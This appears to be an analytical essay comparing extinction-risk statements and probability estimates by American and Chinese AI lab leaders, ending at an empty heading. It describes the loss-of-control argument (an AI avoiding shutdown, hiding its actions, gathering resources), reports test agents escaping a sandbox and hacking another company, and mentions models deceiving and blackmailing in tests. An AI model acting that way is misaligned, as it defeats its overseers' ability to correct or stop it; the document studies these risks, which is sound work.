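# Extinction-risk statements and probability estimates from Chinese and American AI lab leaders

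## What counts as an extinction-risk statement, and whose statements are compared

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Researchers have argued about it for decades. Since 2023, several heads of American AI companies have publicly joined the argument. Some have put a percentage on the risk, and three signed a one-sentence statement about it in May 2023. Heads of Chinese AI companies have almost never spoken of it, and when they have addressed it, they have mostly done so by signing joint texts.

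The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two ways that experts worry AI could cause human extinction. The simpler one is misuse, in which a person who wants mass death directs a very capable AI to help with a biological or chemical weapon, or with a cyberattack big enough to cripple the infrastructure people need to survive.

The other route is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Suppose developers train a system far more capable than themselves, but its goals turn out slightly different from the ones they intended because nobody yet knows how to specify or check goals exactly. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help the system reach almost any goal, so if it plans well, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, hide what it is doing, and acquire money, machines and networks. People might then die because the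 system attacks them or because it diverts what they need to other uses. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements from both countries, quotes a short version of this argument that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave to a US Senate committee in 2023. He said that a goal that implies keeping one's own agency is "equivalent to a survival objective". Many people who worry about loss of control expect AI to hasten it by helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

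Many informed people find this scenario far-fetched. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers such an outcome much less likely than nuclear war. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. But between May and July 2026, in a small-scale example of what people worry about, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards.

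### Extinction and wider catastrophe

Most public discussion of AI disaster is about catastrophic risk, which is broader than extinction. It includes mass death, the collapse of society and permanent loss of human control, as well as extinction itself. An engineered pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be a catastrophe but not extinction. Permanent rule by AI systems would also be a catastrophe on most accounts, even if people lived on as well-fed dependants.

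The term "existential risk" can cover more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so people can survive an existential catastrophe. Politicians and executives use the word "existential" more loosely. In Wasil and Durgin's collection, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains it to senators as a possible threat to humanity as a whole, while Representative Don Beyer explains it as "the end of humanity". Beyer plainly means extinction, but it is unclear whether Amodei does.

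P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, is similarly ambiguous. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A p(doom) counts as an extinction estimate only if the speaker has said that it refers to extinction.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. American official usage no longer follows this technical definition of superintelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies using the new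 term and others still writing "AI". An American official who talks about the dangers of superintelligence may now mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

### A number, a signature or a remark

A company leader can go on record about extinction by giving a probability, signing a joint statement, or discussing it in a speech, essay or interview. These are listed from most to least precise.

A complete probability estimate specifies an event, a period and a likelihood, and sometimes a condition such as "if anyone builds superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came close to this in September 2026, when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Other people can dispute that figure or ask him in 2030 whether he has changed it. A speaker who leaves out the event or the period commits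 to far less. Saying only that the risk is "not zero" rules out nothing except complete safety, so it is better treated as a remark than as a numerical estimate. Even a complete estimate does not commit the speaker to a method, and Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Signing a statement commits a person only to its wording. Signers usually did not write the text, which is often worded so that people who disagree about the odds can all sign. For example, signers of the 2023 extinction statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign that in good faith. Longer texts are harder to interpret, since a person who signs a page of policy demands with one mention of existential risk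 may have signed because of the demands.

Remarks vary most of all, and they commit the speaker only to what the words mean in context. In late 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, as Giella reports. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, also spoke late that year, calling self-improving AI a critical path to AGI and warning of new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). The two remarks make much the same point about loss of control, and neither is by itself an extinction statement. Classifying Wang's as "extinction" and Tang's as "governance" would create part of the apparent gap between the two countries.

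Leaks are a separate problem. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) describes a transcript of comments by one of China's least talkative founders. A leaked transcript may be excellent evidence of what a founder thinks, but it does not count as going on record because he did not choose to make his comments public.

Companies also issue warnings in their own name. In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, Anthropic acknowledged that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers favor such disclosures because they weaken investors' claims if the company is later sued over the same danger. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, a set of voluntary safety pledges, also came from companies rather than individuals. Such documents are evidence about corporate conduct but poor evidence of what a particular leader believes or is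 willing to say publicly.

A leader's signature under a sentence that contains the word "extinction" is better evidence of their public position than a p(doom) figure given without a definition of "doom", even though the figure is more precise.

### The companies and who leads them

A lab leader is a serving chief executive, founder or chief scientist of a company that trains leading AI models. Five companies make up the American side:

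- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman was its chief executive at the start of December 2026, when Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, reported his latest remarks.
- Anthropic makes Claude. Its chief executive is Dario Amodei, one of the founders.
- Google DeepMind makes Gemini. It has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, is chief executive, and another co-founder, Shane Legg, is chief AGI scientist.
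- xAI, the maker of Grok, has dropped that name. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and folded it into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In October he announced that the unit, by then SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported. Musk runs SpaceX, and Michael Nicolls is president of the AI unit.
- Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg founded it, and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer.

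The Chinese side has eight:

- DeepSeek is the creation of Liang Wenfeng, who launched it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, as Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, recounts.
- Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Zhang Peng is chief executive and Liu Debing is chairman.
- Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models. Eddie Wu became group chief executive in September 2023.
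- Moonshot AI, founded by Yang Zhilin, makes Kimi.
- MiniMax is a start-up that Yan Junjie founded.
- Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie. Robin Li is its co-founder.
- ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. Zhang Yiming founded it in 2012 and handed the chief executive's job to Liang Rubo in 2021.
- Tencent, the games and messaging company behind WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. Ma Huateng, also known as Pony Ma, is its co-founder.

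Liang Wenfeng, Zhang Peng, Yang Zhilin and Yan Junjie run companies that exist to build AI, as Altman and Amodei do. Ma Huateng and Eddie Wu are more like Zuckerberg, since they run very large businesses in which AI is one line among several. Silence about extinction is not very surprising from Ma, who heads a games and messaging company, but it is more interesting from Liang, who founded DeepSeek.

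### Company heads, staff, former executives and professors

News stories about AI danger tend to group together people in quite different positions. A serving company head can change what the company builds, and investors, customers and regulators listen to them. A staff researcher may understand the systems better but does not decide the company's direction. Axios quotes Jacob Coxon of Anthropic as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". He was speaking for himself, and he resigned the same month, September 2026. Former executives are no longer responsible for a company, so they are freer to warn of danger or, like LeCun, to dismiss it. Professors are not responsible for a company either, though senior ones in China often advise the government.

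Mixing these groups distorts the Chinese record far more than the American one. Without professors and former executives, the American record still includes Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, but very little of the Chinese record remains.

Wasil and Durgin's collection shows how the Chinese record can seem fuller than it is. They conclude that experts in both countries worry about AGI, runaway self-improvement and systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University write that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University imagines AI systems that harm people to protect their own survival. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans who are unkind to other forms of life. Nobody quoted on the Chinese side runs an AI company, partly because the two researchers gave priority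 to officials and elite academic institutions in their Chinese search. The collection is good evidence that Chinese scientists discuss extreme risk, but it doesn't show whether company heads do.

One of the people they quote is Zhang Yaqin, usually Ya-Qin Zhang in English, who likens AI to nuclear technology and wonders whether humanity would have been better off never finding uranium. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so his statement belongs with those of professors and former executives rather than with Baidu's.

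Tang Jie is harder to classify. He co-founded Zhipu, which makes him a lab leader by the definition above, but he is not among the nine directors named in 智谱's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), the stock-exchange notice of the votes at its annual meeting. The notice lists him as a shareholder with about 6% of the company in his own name. Tang therefore speaks as a founder with a large stake, while Zhang Peng speaks as chief executive.

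### The Chinese terms

Searching only for the Chinese word for "extinction" misses most of the relevant material, while "AI safety" brings up a lot that is irrelevant.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | English sense | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 灭绝 | mièjué | extinction, as of a species | the only one of these terms that means extinction outright |
| 生存风险 | shēngcún fēngxiǎn | existential risk; literally "survival risk" | business writers also use 生存 for the survival of a firm |
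| 失控 | shīkòng | loss of control | the usual phrase in official texts; also an everyday word for a car that skids |
| 通用人工智能 | tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng | AGI | some translators write "general-purpose AI" |
| 安全 | ānquán | safety, and also security | covers content control and data protection |

Wasil and Durgin started their search with 通用人工智能, which they describe as the most common Chinese term for AGI, and it led them to 生存风险 and to 对齐 (duìqí), "alignment". A founder who mentions 生存风险 may mean a threat to humanity or the risk that the company runs out of money, and only the surrounding sentences show which.

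The word 安全 probably causes the most confusion in translation. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued security requirements for generative AI in 2024. In the passages that Wasil and Durgin quote, the committee tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans or copy themselves. It also lists content that "violates core socialist values" among the main security risks. A Chinese executive who promises 安全 could be referring to either kind of risk.

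## The probabilities American lab leaders have given

Most of the American percentages come from two company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a very wide range in 2011. The figure that drew the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, a member of Anthropic's staff, in September 2026. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have warned of disaster for years, but mostly without giving percentages, and several other executives prefer to discuss the benefits.

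In the table below, a dash means that the published quotation comes without its question.

| Speaker | When and where | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | June 2011, interview | How likely are extinction-level consequences from AI? | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei | July 2023, Fortune Brainstorm Tech, Utah | Is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "maybe 10% or 20%" that "this will go wrong" |
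| Elon Musk | September 2023, meeting with US senators | – | "above zero" that AI kills everyone |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023, venue not listed | – | 10% to 25% that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Elon Musk | October 2024, investment summit in Saudi Arabia | – | 10% to 20% that AI goes bad |
| Elon Musk | February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | – | "only 20% chance of annihilation" |
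| Elon Musk | March 2025, interview with Senator Ted Cruz | How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity? | "20% likely, maybe 10%", in 5 to 10 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | What is his p(doom)? | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger (staff) | September 2026, post on X | None; he was replying to a colleague's resignation | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade |

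The wording of several of these remarks comes from a list compiled by ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The list gives the month of each remark but not the venue. Because it collects warnings, it tends to omit any reassurances that followed.

### Dario Amodei

In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, but he gave no probability.

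Amodei gave his first figure six years later, on 10 July 2023, at a Fortune conference in Deer Valley, Utah. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that when Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn asked about existential risk, Amodei sorted his worries by how soon he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within a couple of years, he thought, models that were better at science and biology would let people do "very bad things" that they couldn't do before. Later, models that act in the world might become too autonomous to stop, and he placed existential risk at the extreme end of this worry. He told the audience not to "freak out" about it because it wasn't going to happen tomorrow.

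Amodei gave the number only when Kahn asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist. He guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". By then "this" meant AI in general, and "go wrong" could cover anything from a bioweapon to a machine takeover, so his answer is hard to call an extinction estimate, even though the conversation had started with existential risk.

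By October he was more specific about the size of the disaster. ControlAI quotes him as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." This estimate of catastrophic risk would include a collapse that most people survived.

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, in a column on whether the pessimists might be right, gave Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% without this wording. It then said that the makers of AI put the odds of it wiping out humanity at between one in ten and one in five. A reader of the column would reasonably conclude that Amodei had estimated the odds of extinction.

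Three months later Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked him on stage in Washington for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. He then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, but his answer was much looser, perhaps because he disliked the question. The two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling outcome. He can hardly have meant that literally, and he was probably expressing something like three-to-one optimism. ControlAI quotes only the 25% figure.

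The top of Amodei's range went from 20% to 25% between July and October 2023, and he gave 25% again two years later. He words these answers loosely, so the small rise doesn't show that he changed his mind.

Amodei's fullest account of the danger, the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much more guarded about odds. It gives no percentage for catastrophe in the introduction, which sets out his overall view, or in the chapter on what he calls autonomy risks, meaning AI systems that pursue aims of their own. In the introduction, he writes that nothing in the essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood" and that, if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good". His 25% estimate comes from the Axios summit.

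In the autonomy chapter, Amodei argues against two opposite positions. The first is that AI will simply do as people train it to do, so there is nothing to worry about. He answers that companies have already seen their models deceive, blackmail and cheat in tests. The second is that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power and then disempower or destroy humanity. He thinks this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy arguments about them turn out wrong. Without giving a figure, he concludes that misalignment, the failure of a system's aims to match its makers', is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but is "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening".

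He does describe ways AI could cause extinction in the essay. A model might decide that exterminating people is justified because they eat animals, or conclude that it is inside a video game and must defeat all the other players. In the chapter on misuse, he considers mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, and in the worst case mirror life could crowd out all other life on Earth. He worries that a sufficiently powerful AI could help someone make these organisms much sooner than scientists now expect.

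The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds Amodei's essay evasive. He complains that Amodei writes "autonomy" where he should write "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which makes the warning easier to ignore for readers who would rather not listen. He is right about the labels, but the chapter on autonomy is blunter than he allows, since it mentions the extermination of humanity several times. Both there and in his interviews, Amodei avoids giving a probability for that outcome, and the percentages he does give are for something vaguer.

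Amodei also writes in the essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". This can be consistent with an estimate that has barely changed, because a danger can get closer in time without becoming more likely overall. That September, Axios still reported his estimate as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", close to what he had said in 2023.

### Elon Musk

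Musk worried about AI long before he estimated the risk. In October 2014 he guessed that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in March 2018 he called it "far more dangerous than nukes". He first quantified the risk in September 2023, when he told the senators only that the chance was "above zero". By the Saudi summit in October 2024, his estimate was 10% to 20%.

On Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he said that a good outcome was "like 80% likely" and that there was "only 20% chance of annihilation". The word "only" suggests he meant the figure as good news. In *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Time, 2025), Pillay quotes him as adding that he had always expected AI to be an existential risk "and that's turning out to be true".

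A month later, in an exchange with Ted Cruz, Musk gave the most complete estimate by a serving head of an American AI company, with an event, a likelihood and a period. Cruz asked how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk said "20% likely, maybe 10%". Cruz asked for the timeframe, and Musk said 5 to 10 years. Taken at face value, his answers mean a 10% to 20% chance of humanity being annihilated by 2035.

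Musk's figure for killer robots probably shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. "5 to 10 years" might be his guess at when such robots could exist, with the killing coming later. In February he had also given 20% for annihilation by AI in general. Killer robots are only one way that could happen, alongside others such as engineered diseases, so his figure for robots should be noticeably lower, but it was nearly the same. Musk seems to have a preferred number that he gives for whichever version of the question he is asked.

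His later remarks are harder to fit with an 80% chance of a good outcome. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative and would at least like to be alive to see it. In February 2026 he said that he didn't expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, and that it would be foolish to assume there was any way to keep control. If he still thinks a good outcome is likely, most of the good outcomes he has in mind must be ones in which AI is in charge and treats people well, which many other people would count as doom.

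### Altman, Google's leaders and Wang

Sam Altman has made some of the starkest statements of any company head. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That July he said that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The July remark reads as a joke and does not belong in a table of forecasts, though taken literally it puts the chance of doom above 50%, higher than any figure in the table.

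He was serious in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when he said that the bad case was "like lights out for all of us" and that he thought it important to say so. His tone started to soften within weeks. In February he warned that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world", and said that an authoritarian government with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same. In May he signed the extinction statement.

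By 2025 Altman mostly sounded excited. In June he said that the "takeoff" had started and was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company and said that the industry was "building a brain for the world". That summer Fortune (2025) contrasted Amodei's gloom with Altman's past optimism.

In October 2025, an interviewer asked Altman whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to the existence of mankind. He answered "Yes". If he meant it, his view of the danger hadn't changed in ten years, and his cheerfulness that summer reflected only what he chose to talk about. But a one-word reply to someone else's wording is weak evidence. It also ranks the threat without saying how likely it is, and even the greatest threat could be small if the others are smaller.

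In September 2026 Altman sounded worried again, telling Axios that models were developing faster than people could anticipate, that they were becoming superhuman in many capabilities, and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He was expressing uncertainty about where AI is heading, and possibly concern about losing control of it, but he didn't mention extinction.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been steadier. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement, which set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. That October he said that people must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, where the world had taken too long to coordinate a response. This was a weaker comparison, since hardly anyone expects climate change to kill everybody. In February 2025 he said it seemed "insane" to him to claim there was nothing to worry about. Pillay quotes him that same month saying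 that the people leading the technology carried "probably too much" responsibility, and notes that he has called for international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the International Energy Agency. Hassabis evidently takes the danger seriously, but one can't tell from these remarks whether he would put it at 1% or 30%.

Legg, his co-founder, did answer when an interviewer asked him in June 2011 what probability he gave to AI having consequences on the level of human extinction. He said that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. About the latter he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

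Legg's 2011 estimate is clearer than almost any since, because it is plainly about extinction and he says when the period it covers begins. But the top of his range is ten times the bottom, he introduced it by saying that he didn't know, and it is now fifteen years old. In January 2025 he said that his old prediction of human-level AI by 2028 still seemed about right, which by then meant a 50% chance within three years. By his own forecast, the condition attached to his 2011 answer may soon be met. An updated estimate from him would be more useful than more figures from Musk.

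Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and ranks above DeepMind's leaders, gave no number when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom) in June 2025. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic. He argued that if p(doom) were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to lower it, so the danger has a "self-modulating aspect".

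Pichai's argument has some merit, since people do sometimes respond to alarming forecasts by preventing what was forecast. But they have to notice the danger while they can still act on it, and they would not get that chance if an AI system hid what it was doing. The argument works better for a threat that builds up slowly and visibly.

In March 2025, Alexandr Wang of Meta, who then headed the data company Scale AI, discussed the idea of a government crash programme to build superintelligence, similar to the Manhattan Project. He said the typical result would be "extreme escalation" and the worst foreseeable one would be "omnicide", the killing of everyone. He gave no odds, and he was talking more about a race between states than about the behaviour of AI systems.

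### The executives who play the risk down

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Pichai predicted that history would see the present as the start of "a golden age of innovation" and said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Four months later he told Fridman that the risk of doom was pretty high. He may have changed his mind in between, but more likely he says different things at a political summit and in a long conversation with a computer scientist. That is a reason to be careful with any single remark by any of these lab leaders.

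Mark Zuckerberg treats the danger as one of concentrated power. In January 2025, in remarks that Pillay quotes, he said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it". On this view, the best way to stop AI getting out of control is to spread it widely, and he pointed to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious answer to the fear that one company or state will dominate everyone else, but it does little for people who fear the systems themselves. It may well make misuse worse, since people who want to build weapons can also download the models.

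Satya Nadella runs Microsoft, which is outside the five companies compared here but is a major backer of OpenAI. In mid-2023 an interviewer asked him whether the world was on a path to superintelligence. Nadella said he was "much more focused on the benefits to all of us". He explained that the industrial revolution came very late to the part of the world where he grew up, and that he wanted something even bigger that would reach everyone. He was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

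In February 2025 Nadella also argued that law would be the main limit on powerful AI, because a dangerous system would run into trouble in the courts before it could threaten the world. But the law can only delay a release that someone has announced, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. Mustafa Suleyman, Nadella's head of AI, has been much less relaxed. He said in November 2025 that systems which can endlessly improve themselves and adopt their own purposes "must be avoided at all costs".

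Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, is the usual example of an optimist. Fortune describes an industry split between an Nvidia camp and an Anthropic camp, and reports that Amodei escalated his "war of words" with Huang on a podcast in July 2025. Huang's views on extinction in particular are less well documented. In a quotation circulating in September 2026, he called one prominent warning "outlandish". The blogger paddo looked for the original and couldn't find one (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026), so the quotation is better left out of the record.

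Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Pillay she finds some leaders' confidence odd because they think AI will be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody has thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the constraints people put on it. This objection seems to apply to Nadella, who hopes for something bigger than the industrial revolution and trusts the courts to contain it.

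In these remarks, Nadella and Zuckerberg mostly change the subject, without arguing that extinction is impossible or giving a low probability. The firmest rejection came from Yann LeCun, after he had left Meta. This matters for the comparison with China because Chinese company heads are not the only ones who prefer not to discuss extinction.

### The September 2026 resignation

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a blog post about the race to build AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he called such a race risky and favoured voluntary steps to slow down,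 as well as binding rules that might make every company do so.

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread of seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent three years in the industry, nearly all of them at OpenAI. A reporter who interviewed him said on a news programme carried by Twin Cities PBS that he had moved to Anthropic a few months earlier because of its reputation for safety.

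Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the stakes well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He objected that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Coxon thought the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

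He had also given up money to say so. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying at Anthropic agreed in public. Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

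Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the estimate that the chance is above 10%. On the PBS programme, the two statements were merged into "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" that AI makes the human race extinct within a decade, which sounds like a company forecast. Stanciuc also makes the number sound more official than it was by calling Hubinger a serving executive. Hubinger runs a research team and was giving his own opinion.

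Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also wrote in a personal capacity. He made the broader claim that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction" and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon had similarly said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express their fear in private.

Outsiders have reported the same thing for years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, said in May 2023 that he had met nobody in the labs who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in August 2024 that the companies thought there was "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction. These accounts are consistent, and Marks was in a position to know, so they suggest that some leaders are more worried than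 they let on. But the accounts are second-hand and don't name the leaders, so they don't show what figure Altman or Hassabis would give if pressed.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee on Wednesday of that week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gave no probability that anyone would build it that way, and the death of most people would still fall short of extinction.

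Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post drew when he left OpenAI with a safety warning in 2024. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. That is plausible, but the timing must have helped too, because the Hugging Face hack was recent and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Some people thought Hubinger's reply was a blunder, and others thought it was marketing. Ted Cruz, who had asked Musk about killer robots a year and a half earlier, called the thread "scary as hell".

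In a mild official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei went much further. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that swarms of rogue agents might seize control of the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he said on the network's Sunday morning programme, "We need to slow down." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* also quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. paddo reports that he also told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

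paddo is unimpressed, and argues that Amodei accepted the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite treatment. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The gap is real, though "opposite" overstates it, since both men wanted the companies to go more slowly. It is also unusual for a chief executive to side with someone who has just accused his company of gambling with people's lives, and more so a few weeks before a share sale.

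Amodei gives no new percentage in the remarks that CBS News and paddo report. He agreed with Coxon, but that did not commit him to Hubinger's figure, which Hubinger had given as his own estimate. Amodei's latest estimate is therefore still the one he gave at an Axios event a year earlier, when he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% without specifying a date.

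## What the percentages measure and whether they can be compared

Amodei didn't give a date for his 25% estimate, say which outcomes count as things going "really, really badly", or say whether he was assuming that somebody builds superintelligence. A percentage for AI doom can mean many different things unless the speaker specifies the event, the date and any conditions, so two people with the same views about AI can give very different numbers.

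The numbers are related as follows. T is a date, such as the end of 2050, and the upright bar means "given that":

P(catastrophe by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(catastrophe by T | superintelligence by T) + P(catastrophe by T without superintelligence)

The left side is the overall risk. The first term on the right is the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the date, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe by the same date if someone has built it. The last term covers catastrophes where nobody has built it, such as an engineered pandemic that terrorists plan with the help of a weaker system. The formula also works for extinction if "extinction" replaces "catastrophe" in every term.

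### Two worked examples

Suppose two people both see a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of catastrophe by then. If they ignore the risk of catastrophe without superintelligence, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. When an interviewer asks for their p(doom), one says 20% and the other says 40%, because the second assumes the question is about what happens if superintelligence arrives. A listener would think the second person was twice as worried.

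*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports in a note that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. The note mentions that he gave no time horizon, but not that he has also given the figure as conditional on someone creating superintelligence. His overall estimate depends on how likely he thinks that is. It would be about 45% if he thinks it is 90% likely and about 15% if he thinks it is 30% likely, leaving aside any danger from weaker systems.

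According to the same note, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Sundar Pichai argues that humanity would unite to bring down a high p(doom), which is the kind of response Williams's estimate excludes, so they could both be right. In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one contributor asks people to separate the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. The first depends on how hard the problem is, and the second also depends on how competently people deal with it.

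*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) divides p(doom) further, into four component probabilities. In the scenario it matches to Yann LeCun's view, one component is 50% and the other three are 1% each, which gives a total of about 0.01%. The component values are the paper's illustrations, not LeCun's, but they show how someone can think one step towards disaster is quite likely and still have a tiny p(doom).

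The period an estimate covers can make an even bigger difference than its conditions. Suppose the risk of extinction is a constant 10% per decade. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving any one decade and about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of surviving ten in a row, so the risk over a century is about 65%. The risk in a single year is only about 1%. Someone with this view could answer 1%, 10% or 65%, depending on the period they had in mind. By the same arithmetic, a person who says "20% this century" is assuming a risk of only about 2% per decade, and is much less worried than one who says "10% this decade".

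The constant rate is only a assumption to simplify the arithmetic. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect most of the danger in the years around its arrival, with the risk dropping if humanity survives them. Their estimates for twenty years and for a century might be nearly the same. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade therefore doesn't show that he expects a 65% risk over a century.

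### The American figures side by side

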